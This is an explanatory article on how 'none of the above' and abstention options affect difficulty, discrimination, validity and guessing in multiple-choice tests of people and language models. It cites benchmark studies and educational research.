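# How "none of the above" and abstention options change what multiple-choice AI evaluations measure

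## What does a multiple-choice score measure?

In a multiple-choice test, the test-taker picks from a short list of answers to each question. Schools and licensing bodies have long used the format because it is quick to mark. AI researchers compare language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, and they adopted multiple choice for much the same reason, since a program can grade the answers. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found that 40.0% used multiple choice for at least some of their questions and 18.5% used only multiple choice.

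An *item* is one question with its list of options. The option scored as correct is the *key*, and the wrong options are *distractors*. In the simplest scoring, a model's score is the share of items on which it picks the key. Scoring this way assumes that the list contains a right answer and that the model has to choose an option.

Test designers can drop either assumption. They can add "none of the above" (NOTA) to the options and make it the correct answer on some items. They can also let the model decline to answer, through a printed "I don't know" option or a line in the instructions. Some benchmarks already mix designs. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025, *None of the Above, Less of the Right*) counted 352 items with NOTA among their four options in MMLU, a widely used set of 14,042 questions across 57 subjects. Scores often change with the design, and a drop can have more than one cause.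 The central question is whether a changed score reflects what the model knows, how willing it is to choose, or the wording of the test.

### One question in five forms

Tam and colleagues give "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" as an example of an item that can take NOTA. The options are Au, Ag, Fe and Cu, the symbols for gold, silver, iron and copper. The same question can appear in five designs:

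| Form | Options | Correct response | What that response asserts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Au, Ag, Fe, Cu | Au | Au is the best of the four |
| NOTA as a distractor | Au, Ag, Fe, None of the above | Au | Au is right, and not just the best on offer |
| NOTA as the key | None of the above, Ag, Fe, Cu | None of the above | Ag, Fe and Cu are all wrong |
| Printed "I don't know" | Au, Ag, Fe, Cu, I don't know | Au | Au is the best of the four, and the test-taker is sure enough to say so |
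| Right answer deleted, abstention allowed in the instructions | Ag, Fe, Cu | ABSTAIN | Depends on the instruction |

A correct answer to even a standard multiple-choice question supports only a modest claim about what the test-taker knows. Asked for the symbol for gold, a student who has forgotten it but recognises the symbols for silver, iron and copper can reach Au by elimination, and a blind guesser will pick it one time in four. In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) argue that the format is poorly suited to testing knowledge fully, and they prefer to have models construct and explain their answers.

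Adding NOTA as a distractor makes choosing Au a stronger claim. The test-taker is now asserting that Au is correct, because NOTA would be the right choice if Au were merely the least bad option. Which option NOTA replaces also matters. If Cu were the most tempting wrong answer, replacing it with NOTA could make the item easier for a reason that has little to do with what NOTA means.

When "none of the above" is the correct answer to a question asking for gold's chemical symbol, choosing it shows only that the test-taker rejects the other options, Ag, Fe and Cu. A test-taker can reject them by knowing that gold is Au, since an element has only one symbol, or by knowing that they stand for silver, iron and copper, without knowing the symbol for gold.

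All of this assumes that no acceptable answer remains on the list. If one does, some good answers will be counted as failures. Tam and colleagues give the example of an item that asks for the name of an unborn vertebrate that has developed the basic structure of its kind. The key is "a fetus", but when NOTA replaces it, "an embryo", the stage just before, becomes a defensible answer. Kim and Jung (2026) found the same problem in the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*. One item asks for the ratio of 15 toucans to 60 parrots, and after they deleted the key, 1:4, the list still contained 15:60. They discarded 72 of 1,237 items because another option might be right, and 47 more because of problems with the official key.

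A printed "I don't know" is a different kind of option because it describes the test-taker, not gold. Whether it is true depends on whether that person knows the symbol, so an answer key can't mark it right or wrong in advance, and the designer has to decide how many points it earns. Many designers avoid this decision by scoring a blank the same as a wrong answer. *Distractor Efficiency in an Item Pool for a Statistics Classroom Exam* (Testa, Toscano and Rosato, 2018) analysed the results of 848 psychology students in Turin, whose exam gave one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong or missing one. The average score was 16 out of 30, which doesn't show how many of the other 14 points were lost to mistakes and how many to blanks.

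When the right answer is deleted and only the instructions offer abstention, the meaning of a response depends on the wording of one sentence in the prompt. Kim and Jung tried several wordings, including "If you are unsure, answer ABSTAIN" and "If none of the given choices is correct, answer ABSTAIN". A model that is certain the symbol for gold is Au, but is offered only Ag, Fe and Cu, has no clear reason to abstain under the first wording because it is not unsure, while the second covers its case exactly. Kim and Jung compared the wordings using the same scoring rule and the same items, all of which Google's Gemini-3.0-Flash had solved every time with the full list of options. The model picked one of the remaining wrong options 32.5% of the time under the "unsure" wording and 9.1% under the "none correct" wording.

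### Absent answers, ignorance and refusal

Choosing "none of the above" (NOTA) is an answer about the item. It means that no listed option is correct, and it can be wrong like any other answer. "I don't know" describes the test-taker's knowledge instead. Choosing it is a form of *abstention*, which means declining to choose an answer, either through a printed option like this one or under an instruction that permits it. *Refusal* means declining because of an objection to the request. A model may refuse a question it could answer correctly, such as one about building a weapon.

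Benchmarks often combine "I don't know" and "none of the above" into one option. Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?*, built Abstain-QA, a set of 2,900 five-option items that all include the option "I Don't Know/None of the above". That option is the correct answer on half of the items. A model that always picked it would score 50% overall, compared with 20% for random choice, and would get every unanswerable item right. Madhusudhan and colleagues also report accuracy on the answerable half, where such a model would score zero, so the strategy would be noticed. But readers cannot tell from any breakdown of the scores whether a model picked the option because it didn't know the answer or because it judged the other four options wrong.

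In *AbstentionBench* (2025), a language model grades the replies, and its instructions put "I don't know" and pointing out a fault in the question in the same category. *Know Your Limits*, a 2024 survey of the field by Wen, Yao and colleagues, goes further and defines abstention as any refusal to answer a query. The grounds it gives for abstaining are that the query may have no good answer, the model may lack confidence, or a reply may conflict with human values. Its formula gives each ground a value between 0 and 1, and the system declines outright if any value is 0. This is sensible for someone building a chatbot, since the right behaviour is the same in every case, but it doesn't show someone measuring a model why the model abstained.

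The reason matters because a model can be right about one of these statements and wrong about another. Kim and Jung deleted the correct option from items that a model had solved in all three of its runs with the full list. OpenAI's GPT-5, at its low reasoning setting and under the "none correct" wording, still picked one of the remaining wrong options 10.2% of the time.

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, found a mismatch in the other direction. They added "Unknown" as an option to true/false logic problems, all of which had a definite answer, and three models chose it on 34.5% of items on average. The researchers then removed the option and ran the skipped items again. The models got about 66% right. A coin would get 50%, so the models could evidently solve some of what they had passed over, though probably far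 from all of it. But when the researchers asked whether the fault lay with the model or with the item, the models called the item unanswerable in 94.6% to 100% of cases. "I don't know" would often have been true, whereas "this has no answer" was false every time. (The follow-up question was itself a two-option item, with no way to say "neither", so it is not obvious how much weight the replies can bear.)

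A free-text reply can distinguish knowing the right answer from only rejecting the listed ones better than a letter can. *Wait, that's not an option* (2024) studies "reflective judgment", the ability to notice that no listed option is right. Its score gives credit for either pointing this out or supplying the missing answer. If a question asks for the chemical symbol for gold and lists Ag, Fe and Cu, the reply "Au" is evidence that the model knows the answer and rejects the options, while "none of these" is evidence only that it rejects them. The score combines the two kinds of reply, so the difference is visible only in the replies themselves.

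### Numbers for items, tests and confidence

Educational testing has standard measures for how an item behaves, and researchers now apply them to language models. *Difficulty* is the share of test-takers who get the item right, so, confusingly, a lower number means a harder item. The *guessing floor* is the score that random choice would earn, which is 25% with four options. (How to correct for it is a matter for the discussion of option numbers.)

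A worked example from the University of Hong Kong's *Fundamentals Of Item Analysis for Classroom Assessments* (2026) shows why difficulty alone can mislead. On a four-option item, 38 of 150 students chose the key, a difficulty of 0.25, which is about what we would expect if the whole class had guessed. *Discrimination* checks for this by comparing the top 27% of students by total score with the bottom 27%, and subtracting the lower group's success rate from the upper group's. Each group had 41 students, of whom 20 in the top group and 4 in the bottom group were right, which gives (20 − 4)/41 = 0.39. Tam and colleagues treat anything above 0.20 as acceptable. So the strong students were not guessing, and the weak ones did worse than guessers would have, presumably because a distractor drew them in. When the test-takers are models, the two groups are strong and weak models, and discrimination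 depends on which models the researchers included.

*Reliability* is how consistently a test orders the same test-takers. A common estimate from a single sitting is the Kuder–Richardson formula, KR-20:

$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum p_i(1-p_i)}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $k$ is the number of items, $p_i$ is the share of test-takers who get item $i$ right, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the total scores. For 20 items, each of which half the test-takers get right, the sum is 20 × 0.25 = 5. If total scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, the variance is 25 and KR-20 is 0.84, which the University of Washington's *Understanding Item Analyses* rates as very good for a classroom test. If everyone had tossed a coin on every item, the variance would be about 5 and KR-20 about zero.

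The remaining measures matter once a test-taker can express doubt. *Calibration* is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are right. If a model gives 50 answers at 80% confidence, it is well calibrated at that level if 40 are right and overconfident if only 30 are. A model can be perfectly calibrated without knowing any of the answers, for example by guessing on every four-option item and reporting 25% confidence each time.

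*Coverage* is the share of items the test-taker answers, and *selective accuracy* is the share of those answers that are right. If a model answers 80 of 100 items and gets 72 right, its coverage is 80% and its selective accuracy is 90%. If a second model answers all 100 and gets 77 right, its coverage is 100% and its selective accuracy is 77%. The second model has higher plain accuracy, 77% to 72%, but it made 23 errors and the first made 8. Which model did better depends on how much harm an error does, and penalties for wrong answers include that harm in the score.

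### Validity belongs to a claim

*Validity* is how well the evidence supports the meaning someone gives to a score. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), which the American Educational Research Association publishes jointly with two other bodies, call the phrase "the validity of the test" incorrect. Only an interpretation of a score, for some stated use, can be valid. For example, GPT-5 got 98.3% of Kim and Jung's mathematics items right when the correct answer was listed, which is good evidence that it can find the right answer among ten options. When the correct answer was removed, it abstained 88.4% of the time. Using the 98.3% to predict how often it would reject a list with no correct answer would therefore have given an estimate about ten points too high.

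Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, names two ways an interpretation of a test score can fail. The test may leave out part of what it is supposed to measure, or its scores may vary for unrelated reasons, such as "guessing propensities". Whether an influence counts as unrelated depends on the claim being made. When the claim is that a model knows its chemical symbols, a reluctance to pick NOTA is unrelated and lowers the score. But that reluctance is what a test should measure if the claim is that the model will notice when a search tool returns a list with no right answer, and the standard form of the gold question does not measure it.

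The reliability chapter of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* explains that a wrong answer key produces a systematic error, which lowers validity without affecting reliability. If the key to the gold item said Ag instead of Au, every model that knew the symbol would lose the point on every rerun. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) similarly argues that an AI benchmark can produce reproducible scores and still cover too little of what it is meant to measure.

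Wording can also shift a score. *BenchMarker* (2026) found that ten language models were less accurate on items that broke two or more of the usual rules for writing questions. It compared flawed items with different, sound ones instead of rewriting the same items, so part of the gap may come from what the questions asked rather than how they were worded. Benchmark builders often don't check for such problems. Bean and colleagues found that only 53.4% of the articles they reviewed offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

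A benchmark that reports one score from one form of each item therefore cannot separate a model's knowledge from its willingness to answer and the effect of wording. Kim and Jung's design achieves much of the separation. It analyzes only items a model has already solved three times, which holds knowledge roughly constant, and it changes only the abstention sentence, which shows the effect of wording.

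## How does "none of the above" affect human test-takers?

Educational researchers have studied NOTA since at least 1946, when Wesman and Bennett published an experiment that reviewers still cite. Most studies examine whether NOTA makes an item harder and whether a test that includes it still separates strong students from weak ones. Both results depend on whether NOTA is the correct option (a *NOTA-keyed item*) or a wrong one (a *NOTA-distractor item*).

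### Harder items, with exceptions

Frary (1991) found that NOTA made items harder both as the correct answer and as a distractor. Nejati and Morady (2015), in *Effectiveness of Options in Multiple-choice Items*, report that his items were only minimally harder when NOTA was the correct answer than when it was a distractor, and that he welcomed the extra difficulty. In 1992, Knowles and Welch's meta-analysis of the existing studies found no statistically significant effect on difficulty or discrimination. Scores with NOTA were nonetheless 1.00 point lower, according to Atalmış and Kingston (2017) in *Three, four, and none of the above options in multiple-choice items*. This nonsignificant drop is weak evidence that NOTA has no effect, and averaging over both roles could hide a larger effect in one of them.

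DiBattista and colleagues (2014) used a general knowledge test to study "none of the above" (NOTA) separately as a distractor and as the correct answer. Atalmış and Kingston report that items with NOTA as a distractor were no harder than ordinary ones, while items with NOTA as the correct answer were significantly harder. Klapproth (2025), in *Welche Rolle spielen Distraktoren in Multiple-Choice-Aufgaben für die Testqualität?*, relays their explanation. An ordinary item only requires students to recognise the right answer, but when that answer is missing, they have to recall it. Students who can't recall it compare the options and pick the one that looks closest to correct.

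Pachai's *Evaluating the use of 'none of the above' in multiple choice testing* describes an experiment built into two real exams for McMaster University's introductory psychology course, which about 3,000 students take each year. Each exam had five experimental questions and came in five versions. Across the versions, every question appeared once without NOTA, once with NOTA as the correct answer, and once with NOTA in place of each of its three distractors. Each student saw every arrangement once per exam, so differences between groups of students could not favour any arrangement.

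One question in Pachai's study asked about Harlow's experiments, in which infant monkeys raised with surrogate mothers became attached to the one that gave the most contact comfort. In the version without "none of the above" (NOTA), 19% of students chose the mother that most often delivered food, 17% the one present for longest, and 4% the one present in danger. Replacing the food option with NOTA therefore removes a much stronger distractor than replacing the danger option. Across the questions, Pachai found that items were harder when NOTA was the correct answer, and that NOTA worked less well as a distractor than a good wrong answer.

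Other researchers chose which distractor to replace in different ways, so their results for NOTA as a distractor are not strictly comparable. Atalmış and Kingston list studies in which NOTA replaced the most popular distractor, the least popular one, or one picked at random. Their own experiment mixed these methods. In it, 585 American seventh- and eighth-graders answered 27 mathematics items: nine with four ordinary options, nine with three, and nine with three plus NOTA as a distractor. The NOTA items were harder than the three-option items but not significantly harder than the four-option ones, so NOTA apparently added about as much difficulty as an ordinary fourth option.

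In an Icelandic study, students did worse when NOTA was a wrong option than when it was the right answer, which reverses the usual order. Jonsdottir, Jonmundsson and colleagues (2021), in *The effect of the number of distractors*, analysed nearly 30,000 answers to four-option items from 271 students on a university course in probability and statistics. After adjusting for the type of question and the student, they estimated an 89% chance of a right answer without NOTA, 86% when NOTA was the right answer and 82% when it was a wrong option. The software drew each item's options at random from pools of right and wrong statements, so the study did not compare the same item in three forms. But the large number of answers makes the result hard to dismiss as noise.

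Klapproth found a much bigger effect with 128 students and 30 questions on politics and history. Version A of the test had no NOTA option. In version B, NOTA was a wrong option on 20 questions and the correct answer on 10, and version C reversed those numbers. Both versions mixed the two kinds of question so that students couldn't learn that NOTA was always right or always wrong. The average score was 75% on version A, 44% on B and 49% on C. Klapproth concluded that NOTA made the test harder, and that it made no difference whether NOTA was the correct answer or a wrong option.

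The evidence for the second conclusion is thin. In versions B and C, NOTA had the opposite role in a third of the items from its role in the rest, so if all items were equally hard, the total scores would show only a third of any gap between the roles. In version C, a student who ticked NOTA on every item would also have scored 20 out of 30, well above the actual average of 14.7. Nejati and Morady cite a rule from Mehrens and Lehmann (1984) that guards against this by making NOTA the key on about one in *c* of the items that include it, where *c* is the number of options. For Klapproth's four-option items that would be a quarter, but in version C it was two thirds. The Icelandic course followed the rule almost exactly, with NOTA as the key on 251 of 960 items. Klapproth's students also found the test through Instagram or WhatsApp and took it unsupervised on their own devices, which may partly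 explain the large drop.

Nejati and Morady's own study is the main one to find that NOTA made items easier. They gave 142 Iranian high-school pupils a 32-item English reading test, and two weeks later gave them the same test with NOTA added to eight items. They fitted a statistical model that estimates each item's difficulty, its discrimination and the success rate of the weakest test-takers, a measure of guessing. The average difficulty of the eight items fell from 1.54 to 0.91 (lower is easier), and six of the eight became easier.

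Nejati and Morady's study is a weak counterexample to the finding that NOTA makes items harder. The pupils had already seen the questions, and no second group took the original test twice, so the study can't separate the effect of practice from that of NOTA. Estimating three numbers per item from 142 pupils is also hard, and several of the difficulty estimates have standard errors above 1. The study pools the eight items instead of reporting the two roles of NOTA separately. Nejati and Morady also state in their summary that NOTA increased guessing, but their guessing estimates were 0.19 without NOTA and 0.18 with it, a difference they call negligible.

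### Why elimination stops working

*Multiple-choice test items with "none of the above" as an alternative* analyses idealised tests mathematically. It finds that items with "none of the above" (NOTA) are harder than the same items without it, whether NOTA is the correct answer or a distractor, and whether the scoring rule encourages or suppresses guessing. When NOTA is the correct answer, guessing offsets part of the extra difficulty, because test-takers will seem to favour NOTA.

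A toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose a student has a 50% chance of knowing whether each ordinary option on a four-option item is right or wrong. The student has no false beliefs, can't recall an answer that isn't listed, and guesses evenly among the options they haven't ruled out.

| Form | Student is certain of the answer | Student is right, counting guesses |
|---|---|---|
| No NOTA | 56% | 73% |
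| NOTA-distractor | 50% | 68% |
| NOTA-keyed | 13% | 47% |

Without NOTA, the student recognises the key half the time and can sometimes find it otherwise by ruling out all three distractors, so the overall chance of a correct answer is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5³ = 0.56. When NOTA is a distractor, elimination no longer helps, because the student can rule out NOTA only by knowing that the key is right. When NOTA is the key, the student can reach it only by rejecting all three other options, which happens one time in eight.

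Guessing then helps most on the NOTA-keyed item. Students never eliminate NOTA, so an unsure student picks it 39% of the time, compared with 25% for blind guessing. The same elimination process favors NOTA when it is a distractor, where it accounts for 55% of the wrong answers in this model. Klapproth found a similar share, 54%. When NOTA was a distractor, students chose a wrong option 62.5% of the time and NOTA itself 33.6% of the time. The match is partly luck, since the 50% in the model is arbitrary. Still, students can pick NOTA more often than other wrong answers without preferring it.

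In the toy model, items are always hardest when "none of the above" is the correct answer. This matches the results from DiBattista and colleagues but not those from the Icelandic students. The model leaves out test-takers' false beliefs, which can reverse the order of difficulty.

### A right choice from a wrong belief

The main objection to NOTA-keyed items is that a student can get full marks on one while holding a false belief about the subject, which is worse than ruling out the other options without knowing the answer. Nejati and Morady give the example of a question asking for the capital of Russia, with London, Paris, Madrid and "None" as the options. A student who believes that the capital is St Petersburg will reject all three cities and choose "None".

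The gold item from earlier shows how much this can matter. In a hypothetical class of 100, 60 students know that the symbol for gold is Au, 20 believe it is "Go", and 20 have no idea. Students who have no idea, or whose answer isn't listed, guess evenly among the options. The table shows how many in each group would earn the mark.

| Students | No NOTA: Au, Ag, Fe, Cu | NOTA-distractor: Au, Ag, Fe, NOTA | NOTA-keyed: NOTA, Ag, Fe, Cu |
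|---|---|---|---|
| 60 who know Au | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 20 who believe "Go" | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| 20 with no idea | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 70 | 65 | 85 |

On the NOTA-keyed item, 25 of the 85 marks go to students who don't know the symbol, compared with 10 of 70 on the ordinary item. Students who believe the symbol is "Go" don't find it among the options, so they choose NOTA with complete confidence. On the NOTA-distractor item they lose the mark by doing the same, and only 5 of the 65 marks go to students who don't know the answer. False beliefs therefore make NOTA-keyed items easier and NOTA-distractor items harder. A mixture of false beliefs and plain uncertainty could produce the order found in the Icelandic study, though Jonsdottir and colleagues did not record what their students believed.

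This only works when the false answer is missing from the list. If the 20 students had believed that gold was Ag, they would have chosen Ag on all three forms and scored nothing. Careful item-writers use common mistakes as distractors, so the objection applies less to well-made items than to those whose writer ran out of plausible wrong answers. Yet Klapproth recommends NOTA mainly when distractors are hard to write. That is reasonable when NOTA is a distractor, but it makes undeserved marks more likely when NOTA is the key. Klapproth also suggests that choosing NOTA correctly indicates understanding rather than recognition, but the students who believe gold is "Go" are a counterexample.

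Success rates alone can't show how often students earn marks this way. Pachai proposed asking students who correctly choose NOTA to write in the right answer for a bonus. This would distinguish students who know that gold's symbol is Au from those who believe it is "Go" and those who have only ruled out the symbols for silver, iron and copper.

### Discrimination and reliability

A harder item can still discriminate well. Klapproth measured discrimination as the correlation between an item and the rest of the test. The average was 0.449 without NOTA, 0.402 in the version with mostly NOTA-distractor items and 0.378 in the version with mostly NOTA-keyed items. Reliability fell in the same order, from 0.904 to 0.879 to 0.865. None of these differences was statistically significant, but Klapproth acknowledges that the sample was probably too small to detect them. He had calculated that he needed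 153 students to detect even a medium-sized effect on scores. The data are compatible with his conclusion that NOTA doesn't substantially reduce discrimination or reliability, but they are also compatible with a modest reduction.

Atalmış and Kingston found no significant difference in discrimination or reliability among their pupils, and Pachai found none in discrimination. Older results conflict. Tollefson and Tripp (1983) reported that items with NOTA as the correct answer discriminated better than ordinary items or items with NOTA as a distractor. In *A Comparison of Item Difficulty and Item Discrimination of Multiple-Choice Items*, Tollefson and Chen (1986) tested questions on measurement, statistical terms and synonyms. Nejati and Morady list that study among those in which NOTA reduced discrimination.

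Reviewers disagree about whether Rich and Johanson (1990) found that NOTA improves discrimination. Klapproth, Atalmış and Kingston, and Nejati and Morady all cite the paper as evidence that it does, but Tam and colleagues quote discrimination figures from the same paper that show no improvement (0.584 without NOTA and 0.581 with it). Reliability, measured by KR-20, was 0.828 without NOTA and 0.865 with it, in a test where NOTA was the correct answer to half the items that offered it. The reviewers may be referring to different analyses. Until someone reconciles the two accounts, Rich and Johanson's result is poor support for either side.

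The idealised-test analysis offers an explanation for the confusion. When a test mixes formats, ordinary items discriminate better than NOTA items unless the ordinary items are in the minority. This is likely because discrimination measures how closely an item tracks the total score, which comes mostly from the more common format. If 25 of 30 items are ordinary, the total largely reflects how well students recognise right answers, so another ordinary item will track it closely. If 25 include NOTA instead, the total depends much more on rejecting wrong answers, and the ordinary items lose their advantage. Two researchers could therefore use identical NOTA items in different tests and reach opposite conclusions.

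This explanation for why the literature disagrees is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it by deliberately varying the mix. The mix within a test also can't explain Klapproth's figures, because he compared a test that had no NOTA items with two tests in which every item had NOTA.

The ability of the students probably matters as well. In the toy model, let *a* be the chance that a student knows whether a given option is right. The chance of a correct response is then

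$$P_{\text{ordinary}} = a + \frac{1-a^4}{4}, \qquad P_{\text{NOTA-keyed}} = \frac{1-a^4}{4(1-a)}$$

Two weak students with *a* = 0.2 and *a* = 0.3 differ in their chances of success by 10 percentage points on the ordinary item and by 4 on the NOTA-keyed one. For two strong students at 0.8 and 0.9, the gap is 4 points on the ordinary item and 12 on the NOTA-keyed one. Strong students nearly always recognise a right answer, so an ordinary item does little to distinguish them, but having to reject every option still does. On this reasoning, NOTA-keyed items would improve an easy test and worsen a hard one. False beliefs would complicate this, because students can gain marks from them that they haven't earned.

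### Logic or data?

Textbooks on testing have long advised against NOTA. Haladyna and Downing (1989) collected from such books 43 rules for writing multiple-choice items, and Pachai notes that researchers had tested only about half of them empirically. In the 2002 revision by Haladyna, Downing and Rodriguez, opinion on NOTA was more evenly divided, with 48% of the authors they reviewed saying that item-writers should never use it and 44% accepting it with care.

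Gross (1994) argued that the question could be settled without more data. He wrote that an item with NOTA as the correct answer "rewards examinees with serious knowledge deficiencies or misinformation", and that test-writers should drop any format that makes it harder to tell misinformed candidates from those with full knowledge. Haladyna, Downing and Rodriguez were more permissive, concluding that NOTA "should remain an option in the item-writer's toolbox", but they advised novices to avoid it because its effects are complex.

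Gross is right that good average statistics don't answer his objection. If the 20 students who think the answer is "Go" are middling students, they fall into neither the top group nor the bottom group, so the item can discriminate well even though all 20 get a mark for a mistake. But logic alone can't establish how many such students there are, and there may be very few when the distractors include the common errors. His argument also applies only to items where NOTA is the correct answer, because a misinformed student who chooses NOTA when it is a distractor gets no mark.

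García-Pérez (1993) makes the best-known case for NOTA in *In defence of 'none of the above'*. Jonsdottir and colleagues say he makes strong arguments for preferring such items to conventional ones when the aim is to estimate ability accurately, and they recommend including NOTA in online practice systems like theirs. Klapproth links the benefit to difficulty, since a harder test can measure ability better. The class of 100 shows one way a NOTA-distractor item could help. Fewer of its marks go to students who don't know the answer, so each mark is better evidence of knowledge.

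However, a designer can't just keep the items where NOTA is a distractor and drop those where it is correct. Nejati and Morady cite a suggestion by Payne (2003) that NOTA should always be the wrong choice in mathematics tests, and call it a strange practice. Students who noticed the pattern would ignore NOTA, leaving a four-option item with three real options. NOTA has to be correct on some items to be a credible distractor, and Gross objects to those items. As a compromise, a designer could include some NOTA-keyed items without scoring them or, as Pachai proposes, give full credit on them only to students who supply the missing answer.

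Some items can't use NOTA as either the correct answer or a distractor. Klapproth gives the example of a question about where researchers usually set the level of statistical significance, with the options "below 5%", "5%" and "above 5%". These cover every possibility, so NOTA could never be true.

### Effects on later learning

Teachers have another reason for caution, because NOTA can reduce what students learn from a test. Answering questions about material usually helps students remember it, which psychologists call the testing effect. Nejati and Morady report that Odegard and Koen (2007) found that this benefit disappeared when NOTA had been the correct answer on the first test, but remained when it had been a wrong one. When NOTA is the correct option, the student never sees the true answer and may spend time considering several false ones.

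Butler's 2018 review of multiple-choice testing, which considered both assessment and learning, advises never offering NOTA, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *For better multiple-choice tests, avoid tricky questions, study finds* (2018). Jonsdottir and colleagues are less worried about wrong options harming memory in practice systems like theirs, which explain the correct answer to students after each response. The same reasoning should also apply to items where NOTA is the correct choice, because the explanation supplies the answer missing from the options.

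## What does the number of options change?

Most experiments with "none of the above" (NOTA) kept the number of options fixed and changed the content of one. A designer can also change the number of options. More options lower the chance of guessing correctly, but they also add wrong answers that may or may not tempt test-takers, and give them more to compare. Only the effect on guessing has an exact formula, which holds only if test-takers who don't know the answer guess at random.

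### Correcting for luck

On an item with *k* options, the guessing floor is 1/*k*, so it falls from 25% with four options to 10% with ten. To estimate how much of a score is luck, suppose that a test-taker knows the answers to a share *c* of the items and guesses blindly on the rest. The accuracy *A* is then

$$A = c + \frac{1-c}{k}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c = \frac{A - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

The value of *c* is the chance-corrected score. An accuracy of 40% becomes (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75 = 20% with four options and (0.40 − 0.10)/0.90 = 33% with ten. Out of 100 four-option items, such a test-taker knew 20 answers and guessed another 20 correctly. With ten options, the same score means about 33 known answers and 7 lucky ones. (Deducting 1/(*k* − 1) of a point for each wrong answer gives the same result, which is why exams often use that penalty.)

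The correction never changes the ranking of models that answered every item on the same test, because it applies the same subtraction and division to every score. It matters when comparing tests with different numbers of options. More options also make scores less noisy. If a test-taker knows 20 of 100 answers and guesses the rest, the corrected score has a standard deviation of about 5 points with four options and 3 with ten.

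The formula overestimates knowledge when the test-taker can rule out some options without knowing the answer. Take someone who knows 20 of 100 four-option answers and can rule out two distractors on each of the other 80 items. Guessing between the remaining two options adds 40 right answers, for a score of 60%. The formula corrects this to 47%, more than twice what the person knows. Adding six distractors to every item makes the error worse if the test-taker can rule out all six. The score is still 60%, but the formula now subtracts less for guessing and gives 56%.

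Tempting distractors cause the opposite error. In the University of Hong Kong's example, the class as a whole did no better than blind guessing, so the formula estimates the class's knowledge at about zero, although nearly half of the strongest students chose the correct answer.

For language models, the real floor can be well above 1/*k*. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on MMMU-Pro, a ten-option benchmark of questions about images, without showing them the images. The models scored between 22% and 33%, although random guessing would get about 10% right and the benchmark's builders had already removed questions that a text-only model could answer. These right answers may come partly from clues in the questions and partly from clues in the options. Either way, subtracting 10% for luck still leaves many right answers that don't depend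 on understanding the image.

### Why three options are often enough for people

Research on human tests supports using few answer options. In a 2005 meta-analysis of 80 years of studies, Rodriguez concluded that an item should have one correct option and two plausible distractors. Ohio State University's *How Many Options Should a Multiple-choice Question Have?* (2018) quotes his finding that adding more does "little to improve item and test score statistics". On average, cutting the options from four to three raised the share of right answers by about 4.4 percentage points and discrimination by 0.03.

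A fourth option adds so little because many distractors attract almost nobody. In *An assessment of functioning and non-functioning distractors in multiple-choice questions*, Tarrant, Ware and Mohammed (2009) counted a distractor as *non-functioning* if fewer than 5% of students chose it, or if the students who chose it tended to have higher total scores. Of the 514 four-option items they examined from nursing exams in Hong Kong, 47% had at most one functioning distractor, so students had at most two serious options. *An investigation into the optimal number of distractors in single-best answer exams* found that 55.3% of 1,920 distractors in five-option medical exams were non-functioning. No student had ever chosen 17.8% of them.

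Removing a distractor that nobody chooses raises the score expected from blind guessing but doesn't make the item easier. *A comparison of 3- and 4-option multiple-choice items* (Chen, Harman and colleagues, 2023) shows this with two 150-item exams for anesthesiologists in training, from which the examiners dropped the weakest distractor of every item. The average score rose from 65.7% to 67.7% on the critical care exam and went from 71.8% to 71.7% on the pediatric exam. If physicians who didn't know an answer had guessed blindly, the scores would have risen by about 4 and 3 points, respectively. On the pediatric exam, 29.3% of the items had a distractor that nobody had picked the year before, so those items effectively had only three options already. Reliability went from 0.75 to 0.74 on one exam and from 0.62 to 0.67 on the other.

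Different physicians took the two versions of those exams, a year apart, so differences between the two groups could explain part of the change. Sunsundegui, Llorente-Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Number of Distractors in Multiple-Choice Questions*, avoided this problem by mixing both formats within the same medical exams. They picked half the items at random and asked each item's author to delete the least relevant distractor. Across 198 items, both formats had a median share of right answers of 68% and an average discrimination of 0.29. A sample this size could miss a difference in discrimination of about 0.04, but not a large one.

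Using fewer options also saves time. In a small randomized trial by Al-lawama and Kumwenda (2023), *Decreasing the options' number in multiple choice questions*, students needed 40 seconds per item with three options and 55 with five. Only 53 students finished, too few to conclude much from the trial's other results, such as a reliability of 0.89 with three options and 0.81 with five.

Time is central to the theoretical case for three options, which Tversky made in 1964. Suppose a test has room for 60 options in total. The designer could write 15 items with four options, 20 with three or 6 with ten. The number of different ways to fill in the answer sheet is then

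$$4^{15} \approx 1.1 \text{ billion}, \qquad 3^{20} \approx 3.5 \text{ billion}, \qquad 10^{6} = 1 \text{ million}$$

Three options per item give the most possible answer sheets in a given testing time, which lets a test draw finer distinctions between people. But this argument assumes that an item with three options takes three quarters as long as an item with four. Physicians in the study by Chen and colleagues saved only 6% of their time on one exam and 3% on the other with fewer options, presumably because they spent most of their time reading and thinking about the case. The argument hardly applies to language models, which can read extra options with very little extra computation.

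Some tests do better with more than three options. Guo, Zu and Kyllonen (2018), in *A Simulation‐Based Method for Finding the Optimal Number of Options*, simulated removing options from an eight-option test and settled on about five. Al-lawama and Kumwenda cite an older experiment by Budescu and Nevo in which five options gave higher reliability on complex questions. Tweed (2019), in *Adding to the debate on the numbers of options for MCQs*, thinks a realistic exam should offer more than a handful of options because doctors making broad clinical decisions have that many to consider. The human studies show that examiners rarely write a third distractor that tempts anyone, but they provide much less evidence about what a tempting one would add.

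### Ten options, then 160

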